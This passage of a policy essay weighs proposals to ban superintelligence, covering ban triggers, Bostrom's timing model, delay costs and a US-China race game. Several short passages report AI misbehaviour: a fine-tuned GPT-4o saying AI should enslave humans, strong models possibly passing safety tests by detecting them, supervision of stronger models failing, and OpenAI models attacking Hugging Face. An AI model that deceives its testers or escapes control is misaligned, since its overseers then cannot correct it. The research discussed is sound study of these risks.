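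METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without any faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who watched only training compute would have missed the change. A fixed limit on training compute would still have stopped very large new models, but developers could keep improving smaller ones with better methods. A company could also stop training and use its existing models for research. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI suggested in November that companies track the pace by publishing their models' perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity would reflect better methods as well as more computing, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do after later training.

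Precursor capabilities are closer to the actual danger. The lawyer's essay on outcome-based bans recommends thresholds as definite as those for nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and suggests autonomous replication and large-scale acquisition of resources as candidates. The nuclear rules are slightly less definite than this comparison implies, since inspectors use the 8 kg figure mainly to decide how much missing plutonium they must be able to detect. Still, these capabilities are harder to measure than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

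The Act's first precursor trait, which concerns AI research, would be hard to apply because nobody can measure how much a model contributes to research. In November, Anthropic judged that its research as a whole was on course to double in pace, but that its newest released model had not doubled it. A judge would have to decide whether to attribute a company-wide speed-up to any particular model. A list of precursors would also miss dangerous abilities that its drafters had not foreseen.

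A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would target the feedback itself. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its findings, and proposed his "skinny bill" soon afterwards. According to Reason, he said the restriction should last "until we have better control on the situation", which would make it conditional, unlike the Act's permanent ban on superintelligence. His only explanation of how it would work has been to point back to the Act.

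Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced a similar plan. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *Civilizational extinction risk* that Khanna drew on talks with safety groups, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

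Whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would come too late depends on how much human involvement it allows. Dario Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor with no human involvement. He calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and says that today's AI can't do it. A ban using that definition would have permitted everything METR measured at Anthropic, where people were still in charge. A company could also comply by paying someone to approve each step. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. A law that applied only to full automation would likewise fail to cover that earlier speed-up.

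A ban on any AI help with AI research would close this gap, but it would affect almost every developer. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. The ban could also stop a university from using a coding assistant to study how models fail.

Amodei proposes, as a compromise, a delay before new models can help build future ones. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day delay on any new model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models one to two months apart, so at that rate a 90-day delay would often keep a model out of research until its successor had finished training. This would slow the use of AI to build better AI without banning ordinary tools, but it wouldn't stop anyone from eventually building superintelligence.

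thezvi's narrow reading of the 2025 statement, which forbids only actions with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence, needs no fixed numbers or lists and adjusts as AI improves. If his more recent forecast of full recursive self-improvement is right, it could soon apply to the leading companies' next training runs.

This reading could also allow a series of small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose a company trains ten models in succession, and each has a 5% chance of leading directly to superintelligence if none of the earlier ones has. A regulator might not call 5% substantial, yet the chance that at least one of the ten leads directly to superintelligence is about 40%. The regulator would also have to rely on someone's estimate of the risk, and the developer would usually know the most.

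The table runs roughly from the latest trigger to the earliest.

| Trigger | What it would miss | Useful work it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| A finished superintelligence | Everything before completion, and perhaps months of internal use | Very little |
| An act likely enough to cause superintelligence directly | A series of steps that each carry a small risk | Some of the largest training runs |
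| AI that builds its successor without people | Heavy AI assistance under human direction | Fully automated research, including some on safety |
| Listed precursor capabilities | Abilities that are not on the list or that nobody has tested for | Coding and security tools, and possibly protein design |
| Training compute | Better methods, and research by existing models | Any large model, however harmless |

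Moving down the table gains time by restricting more work that would never have led to superintelligence. Someone who thinks a single failure could be fatal will accept that tradeoff, but someone who thinks AI is more likely to cure diseases than to escape control won't. Neither METR's findings nor calculations of the delay can settle that disagreement.

### Attempts, investors and inspectors

Defenders of a late trigger can reply that the ban could apply before superintelligence exists. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so a law based on it could punish people for trying to build it. Criminal law already punishes attempts, usually when someone intends the crime and takes a substantial step towards it. Several AI companies openly say they aim to build superintelligence, which would be useful evidence of intent, though their lawyers would probably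 tell them to stop saying it.

A ban could also deter investors long before any system reached the ban's trigger, since few people would put billions of dollars into a product that the government would destroy on completion. But neither this nor the fear of prosecution for an attempt would stop a company from creating superintelligence by accident while making its next ordinary model.

The accidental case is therefore the best argument for an earlier trigger, although governments could also reduce the delay. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Khanna's bill would go further by placing independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and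 requiring them to report directly to the new agency.

If inspectors like these cut the delay from six months to one, task length would multiply by about 1.2 before the government acted, instead of 2.8. Lawmakers who wanted to stop AI short of 160-hour tasks could then set the trigger at about 135 hours instead of 57, which would leave much more useful work legal. But METR's staff have no power to order Anthropic to stop, so the law would have to give that power to someone who could use it within weeks.

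## Could the ban ever be lifted, and what would the wait cost?

Inspectors could help a ban start in time, but a conditional ban must also be able to end, and Dean Ball doubts that it could. He would have stayed silent about a permanent ban, but he couldn't see how research would proceed under one that lasts "until proven safe". His objection applies to the 2025 statement and to any law or treaty that copies its lifting conditions, but not to the Sanders bill, which sets no such conditions.

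### Ball's circle

In the debate that Shapira transcribed, Ball argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. Researchers have to "actually build the thing to some extent" and study it in a constrained setting. His argument has four steps:

1. The ban ends only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable.
2. Scientists will agree only after experiments on a superintelligence, or on large parts of one.
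3. Nobody can run those experiments until somebody builds the system.
4. The ban forbids anyone to build it.

The first and last steps restate the ban, and the third is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives that step some support in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system, because they can probe it, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with safety research. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for five years after that. He chose these rates as illustrations and didn't measure them, but it is plausible that safety research goes faster when researchers know what they are trying to make safe.

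### What weaker systems can show

Researchers have already found serious problems in systems far short of superintelligence. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

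This is useful knowledge about how training can go wrong, and researchers didn't need a dangerous system to learn it. But the same experiments also support Ball's argument, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, showed almost none of the effect. A laboratory limited to small models would probably have missed it.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also exposed a failure of control in a system that people could still shut down. If a ban covered only superintelligence, researchers could still legally study such systems.

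Other questions may be impossible to answer until systems are more capable. A weak model that passes a safety test is probably just safe in that situation, but a much stronger one might pass because it detects the test and behaves as the examiners want. People also can't yet observe how well they can supervise work that no human understands.

They can try to extrapolate, though. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, then estimated how a chain of such supervisors would do against a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. Supervision worked about 52% of the time in debates but only 9% of the time in a war game. Tegmark's summary to Ball was bleaker. He said control failed 92% of the time in the team's most optimistic scenario.

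Weaker systems therefore provide better evidence of danger than of safety. If a control method fails on them, scientists have good reason to expect it to fail on a superintelligence, but a method that works on them may still fail on a superintelligence. The second step of Ball's argument is too strong, because scientists can learn a great deal without building the banned system. He is right, though, that they would have to move from weaker systems to a superintelligence partly on trust.

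The size of that step depends on the ban. On thezvi's narrow reading of the statement, researchers could test one generation after another and would only have to extrapolate from the strongest system the law allowed. A law that also banned precursors would take away the most informative systems, those most like superintelligence. Lawmakers could exempt a few approved laboratories, but Ball objects that this would give them a monopoly.

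### Proof or acceptable risk

Ball uses the word "proven", but the statement asks for broad scientific consensus, which scientists often reach without proof. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the statement is common sense and leaves the detailed policy for later.

Simeon Campos, who founded the French safety group SaferAI, made a bolder reply, which thezvi summarised. Campos said that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. thezvi agrees with Campos against Ball but doesn't believe anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, very low but not zero, as they do with most other things, because never building it would also have serious downsides.

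Tegmark offered nuclear reactors as a model. He told Ball that before a company gets permission to build one, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. This is a good example of a safety case made before construction. It also shows that an acceptable risk depends on what could go wrong. With 400 reactors in the world, that limit for each would allow a meltdown somewhere about every 25 years, a rate no one would accept for human extinction.

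Ball replied that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

That is a hard question for Campos as well as Tegmark. Engineers can test valves and turbine blades separately, measure how often they fail and combine the results. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Until researchers find some, deciding whether a model's risk is at an "acceptable level" would depend mostly on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remains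 unregulated.

### Has any technology met such conditions?

A reader of thezvi's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. He argued that new technologies nearly always cause a moral panic, so the public would never consent and the ban would last more or less forever.

Genetic engineering is a good counterexample to the claim that a ban on research would never be lifted. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

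Cambridge, Massachusetts, then applied something like the second condition. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed.

The biologists had an easier task, because they could test the precautions on harmless organisms and the worst accident they feared would probably have been local. A California law of 1976 supports the reader's argument better. It forbids new nuclear power plants until the federal government has approved a technology for permanently disposing of their most dangerous waste. In 2025 the condition was still unmet. Wisconsin had a similar law from 1983 until 2016, when its legislature repealed it even though the country still had no permanent site for the waste.

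These cases suggest that a conditional ban can end quickly if researchers can meet its conditions themselves. If they can't, it may last until politicians lose patience and repeal it. For superintelligence, researchers might or might not be able to reach scientific consensus. Public buy-in looks more difficult, since 30% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's own poll said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they never changed their minds, support could not exceed 70%, and the statement doesn't say whether that would count as "strong".

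### Who would end the ban?

A law based on the statement would have to create or choose a body to decide that scientists agreed and the public consented.

Officials deciding whether to lift a ban have reason to be slow. They will be blamed if they approve a system that causes a disaster, but if they wait, nobody can identify the patients whom an unbuilt system would have saved. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulators.

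Bostrom adds two reasons why a body might keep postponing. People put off unpleasant things that are close at hand, like a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water each time. The officials may also be neither old nor seriously ill, and so have less to lose by waiting. By the time the new date arrives, others who also have less to lose will have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but that an international body with wide discretion might have no competitors.

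AI companies would push for the ban to be lifted. Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public" on artificial general intelligence or people would not let it build the technology. Requiring public buy-in would give companies a reason to advertise as well as to make their systems safe. Requiring scientific consensus has a similar weakness, because many leading scientists work for the companies or own shares in them.

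A law can limit officials' discretion over when to lift a ban. According to the Sanders and Casar summary, the pause in the Sanders bill could end only once a regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Officials can meet these conditions without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for staff, and an administration could end it by adopting weak rules.

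Sanders had proposed a stricter condition for ending a ban in March 2026, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Even a strict safety law would not end the halt unless it expressly said so, and either chamber could prolong it by doing nothing. Under a sunset clause, a ban would instead lapse unless Congress renewed it. This would answer the objection that a ban would be permanent, but it might let the ban end before anyone had made superintelligence safe.

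The risk of a ban becoming permanent also depends on the type of ban. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a political movement stigmatizes the whole idea of superintelligence. He sees the greatest risk in a tightly enforced international ban, the most effective kind, because development could not continue anywhere else.

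### Lives lost to delay

The accelerationists' main moral argument is that people die while AI is delayed. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His firm invests heavily in AI, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If a machine could cure cancer next year, a government that kept it off the market for ten years would share responsibility for millions of deaths.

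Andreessen's claim that any slowdown in AI will cost lives is too strong. Slowing an AI system that would kill people saves lives, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave many medical tools legal. Tegmark pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and to self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. He would rather develop such tools for 20 years and then build superintelligence safely than rush to build it in three.

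ITIF, the think tank that opposed the Sanders bill, argues that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst dangers are speculative, and that safety work should proceed alongside development. But the tangible benefits come from existing systems. The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers, so this comparison is a better objection to the bill's pause than to a ban on superintelligence.

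Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) describes creating "superintelligent mind children" as humanity's cosmic destiny and duty. Accelerationists who believe this would oppose a ban no matter how many lives it saved.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than colonising the universe quickly. It estimates that each second's delay in colonising the nearby universe loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. But the universe will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

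That conclusion gives full weight to people who don't exist yet. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are already alive (a person-affecting view).

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for a fatal disease. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If its development goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

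Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose also that people can expect to live another 40 years without it, or 1,400 years if it is launched and causes no catastrophe. If x is the chance of catastrophe, launching gives people a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be about 33%.

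The 97% figure applies to a permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders bill. For a temporary ban, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that the risk falls each year as safety research improves, and calculates when further waiting would do more harm than good. The table, from the same paper, gives the best time to launch.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
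|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | At once | After 8 months | After 2.6 years |
| 50% | At once | After 9.4 years | After 3.9 years |
| 80% | After 14.3 years | After 13.8 years | After 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works fast. The best wait is longest when progress falls between those extremes. It is also longer if people care less about the distant future. If the starting risk is 80% and falls 1% a year, Bostrom's best wait rises from 14 years to 76 when he reduces the value of future years by 3% annually.

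When he adds the safety windfall in a more detailed version, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If artificial general intelligence would otherwise arrive in ten years, the risk starts at 20%, and research before then lowers it by only 5% a year, the best plan in his model is to skip the ten years if possible and then pause for about 16 months. The 2025 statement would do nearly the reverse, stopping developers before they had the system.

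Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails. The best policy then has no fixed launch date, and developers wait until the test results are good. This resembles a condition for lifting a ban, although developers in his model already have the system to test.

Commenters on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected that assuming the person-affecting view determines the answer in advance. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. People also care about their children and about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that the view may be part of the truth, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth, and that governments already do far more for living citizens than for distant generations. The paper does not recommend a policy.

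In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counted Bostrom's paper as an example, though at 58 he is in an age group with more to gain than most from an early cure for ageing.

In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder found that the acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. Binder concluded that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the developers.

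### A ten-year delay

Assuming superintelligence would prevent every death, a ten-year ban would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so the delay would result in about 600 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, or 7.3% of everyone alive. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion.

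The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The last two rows of the table include 100 billion future people, roughly as many as have ever lived.

| Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | People who count | Cut in risk that justifies ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | Those alive now | 7.3 points |
| A tenth | Those alive now | 0.7 points |
| All | Those alive now and 100 billion later | 0.6 points |
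| A tenth | Those alive now and 100 billion later | 0.06 points |

Counting years of life instead of deaths can also change the break-even cut. If superintelligence cured diseases but didn't stop ageing, the people it saved, most of them old, might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. The break-even cut would then fall to about 1.8 points.

The calculation slightly overstates the harm of delay, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in a catastrophe anyway. With this correction, the delay must cut the risk by 6.3 percentage points to be justified if the risk today is 20%, and by 3.9 points if it is 50%. Someone who shares Ball's estimate of 0.01% would reject the delay, since there is almost no risk to cut. If Tegmark's 90% chance of losing control meant a 90% chance of extinction, a cut of less than one point would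 be enough.

For most people in between, whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it drops to 7%, which easily justifies the delay. A decline of 1% a year would leave it at 18%, too small a reduction to justify waiting. Ball's circle therefore matters even if it isn't conclusive, because a ban that stopped useful safety research would remove the main reason to wait.

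The 10% case appears to contradict Bostrom, whose table gives an optimal wait of only eight months. The difference comes from the death rate he assumes. To match an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, so 22% would die during a ten-year wait. The actual rate is about 0.7%, because most people alive today are young enough to survive for decades. With that rate, his formula gives an optimal wait of almost 12 years. The true figure is probably nearer ten, since today's population would grow older during the wait and die at a higher rate. Even with the corrected rate, launching at once is still optimal under his formula when safety research is very slow, such as when a starting risk of 20% falls by 1% a year.

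The possibility that a ban becomes permanent can reverse the result. With a starting risk of 20%, as before, 80% of people now alive can expect to reach the long lives Bostrom describes if the launch happens now. If a ban is certain to end after ten years, about 93% survive the wait, so the ban improves their chances if the risk has fallen below 14% by then. But if there is a 10% chance that the ban outlasts everyone now alive, only 83% can expect to reach the launch, and the risk would have to fall to about 4%. If that chance is 20%, the ban would worsen their prospects even if it removed the danger completely.

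Those figures again cover only people alive today, and they are based on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. An 80-year ban would be permanent for nearly all of those people. For humanity it would be a short delay, and a later generation could still lift the ban, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

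## Would a ban hand the lead in AI to China?

The United States and China both develop frontier AI, and an act of Congress would stop only the United States. National-security critics therefore argue that a US ban would only change who builds superintelligence. The calculations about delay don't cover this case, because they assume that humanity makes a single choice about when to build it.

ITIF made this objection to the Sanders bill, saying that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". It argued that the law would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

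Donald Trump complained more broadly in a post on 14 September 2026 that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it (quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). He was responding to the calls for a slowdown that Dario Amodei had made in an essay two days earlier, not to the bill.

Some members of Congress have described AI as a contest that America must win. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, reported on a June event about export controls where two Republicans spoke this way. Representative Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" that the country must not lose. Neither was discussing a ban, but anyone who agrees with them has a reason to oppose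 one.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that people in the industry often tell him America must slow down before a machine escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who relied on this argument also told him they were not experts on China.

As an objection to a ban, the argument needs four premises:

1. China would carry on if the United States stopped.
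2. China could catch up with American companies and overtake them.
3. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage.
4. That advantage matters more than the danger both countries share.

The first premise depends on the type of ban. A unilateral ban leaves China free to build. Under a reciprocal ban, which binds each country only while the other complies, China has agreed to stop too, so the remaining concern is that China might cheat. The Sanders bill would begin as a unilateral ban, while the 2025 statement is compatible with either kind.

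### A two-country game

A simple game shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to build superintelligence, without knowing what the other has chosen. A country that builds it safely gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If either country loses control of it, both lose 9. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first. If neither builds it, both get 0.

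Suppose first that the risk of losing control is 5% if one country builds and 10% if both do. The risk is higher with two because more projects could go wrong and each has less time for safety. A country that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.50. Its rival's is 0.95 × (−1) − 0.05 × 9, or −1.40. If both build, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving each with the expected loss from losing control, −0.10 × 9, or −0.90. Each pair in the table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

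| Risk 5% or 10% | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| United States builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.90, −0.90 |

In the table, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and each gets −0.90, although each would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival wouldn't build would still gain 0.50 by building.

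Now suppose the risk is 20% with one builder and 25% with two.

| Risk 20% or 25% | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| United States builds | −1.00, −2.60 | −2.25, −2.25 |

Building alone now has an expected payoff of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, so each country prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but still prefers to build if the other builds. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk for a single builder reaches 10%.

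The two games call for different agreements. In the high-risk game, each government mainly needs some reassurance, because it should refrain if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that its rival will too. In the low-risk game, a treaty has to deter cheating. If the rival discovers the cheating early enough to start building as well, the cheater gets −0.90 instead of 0.50, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery exceeds about 36%. Whether inspectors could detect cheating that early and that often is a technical question.

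Hawks may object that a Chinese victory would harm America by far more than 1. Suppose the harm from losing is 5 for either country. In the high-risk game, each would still prefer restraint if the other is restrained, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But to choose restraint, each would now need the chance of its rival's restraint to exceed about 67%, instead of 26%. So fear of losing makes a reciprocal ban harder to trust, but it doesn't make the ban a bad idea.

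In both tables, the United States does worse by refraining if China builds regardless, which supports critics of a unilateral ban on an important point. Staying out would be better only if joining the race added a lot of danger. If the risk from China alone were 20%, American participation would have to raise it above about 29%. ITIF still goes too far in claiming that a US ban would do nothing about the underlying risks, because the risk is lower with one country building than with two.

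In the high-risk game, a US ban might be enough by itself, because China's best response is to refrain. But Chinese leaders would have to agree that the risk is high. If they believed the payoffs in the first table when those in the second were correct, they would build, and the United States would get −2.60, the worst result in either table.

Unilateral restraint has had mixed results. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Both governments feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart, so the second case was more like the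 high-risk game.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download, run and change open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the two models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily get round their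 safeguards.

A gap measured in months is only approximate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January and its successor scores 156 in July. If a Chinese model scores 153 in October, it is nine months behind compared with the January model, three compared with the July model, and six if a straight line is drawn between the two American scores.

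Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes a much smaller gap, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. The finding is compatible with Epoch's, because even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models against the US frontier since 2023 | 7 months on average | Unreleased models |
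| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Nationality, since the comparison is between open and closed models |
| AISI, leading open-weight models against closed ones | 4 to 7 months | Everything except hacking and related tasks |
| Stanford, as Caixin Global reports it | 2.7% | The time needed to close the gap |

The most serious omission from Epoch's figures is unreleased models. Anthropic alone had three by early November, so the gap between the leading laboratories may be wider than the gap between their released models. Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

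These measures support the claim that China can stay close behind. They are weaker evidence that it could overtake, because a follower can learn from the leader's successes and mistakes.

### American chips and copied answers

Computing power is the main reason for the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked it from selling them to China since 2019. China also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

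China depends heavily on its rival, the United States, for AI chips. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months.

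The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that China was probably many years behind with its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It was too early to know whether the new rule worked, but an earlier measure suggests that enforcement can work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

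American policy on chips is inconsistent, however. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump was open to letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips had overtaken them. That same week, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, he called exports of advanced chips "destructive" and said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

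Researchers estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. It does better partly through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

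Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. That figure doesn't measure how much Alibaba's models gained, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that three US security agencies called the copying "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, known as distillation.

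These estimates give a rough idea of what would happen if American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies didn't. Chinese companies would reach today's American level in about 7 months at their present pace, or perhaps in as many as 13 if they could no longer copy American models. After that, they would have no better American models to learn from, so their progress would probably slow, but these figures give no reason to think it would stop.

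A unilateral American ban without strict export controls could also help China get chips. The chips that don't go to China now go mostly to American customers. If American developers could no longer train frontier systems, they would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to Chinese companies.

China has other advantages, but they matter less than chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it and electricity is useless for AI without chips. She also cites research showing that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions six years later.

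Qian is writing about a modest slowdown. She thinks researchers come to American companies for computing power, high salaries and work at the frontier. A long ban would take away much of that attraction, so her figures are less reassuring about the Sanders bill than about the slower pace Amodei wants.

### Would the first to build it stay ahead?

The third premise is the hardest to test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) states it bluntly, predicting that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage in AI. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He fears that authoritarian governments would use superintelligence to conquer other countries and totally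 control their own people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how long the advantage would last. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but couldn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb in August 1949. Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that superintelligence, unlike atomic bombs, could improve itself.

Suppose the leader's AI doubles the pace of its research, as METR estimated had happened at Anthropic, while the follower keeps the old pace. In a year the leader makes 24 months' progress at the old rate and the follower makes 12, so a seven-month lead becomes a 19-month lead. The timing could matter a great deal if the speed-up is near. Shapira notes in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* that the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027.

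So far, though, the lead doesn't appear to have grown in this way. AISI measured a smaller gap in 2026 than in 2025, and Epoch's latest figure for the gap with open-weight models is below its long-run average for Chinese models. Copying helps followers share in the leader's progress. The gap could still widen if American companies used their best models only internally, because Chinese companies couldn't copy them.

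A decisive advantage would also be dangerous for the country about to gain it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that a government facing a rival close to superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war, because it would expect to be helpless once the rival succeeded. A more decisive advantage would strengthen this motive. Anyone who argues from the third premise should therefore count the risk of an attack as a reason against racing.

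### What Chinese officials and companies say

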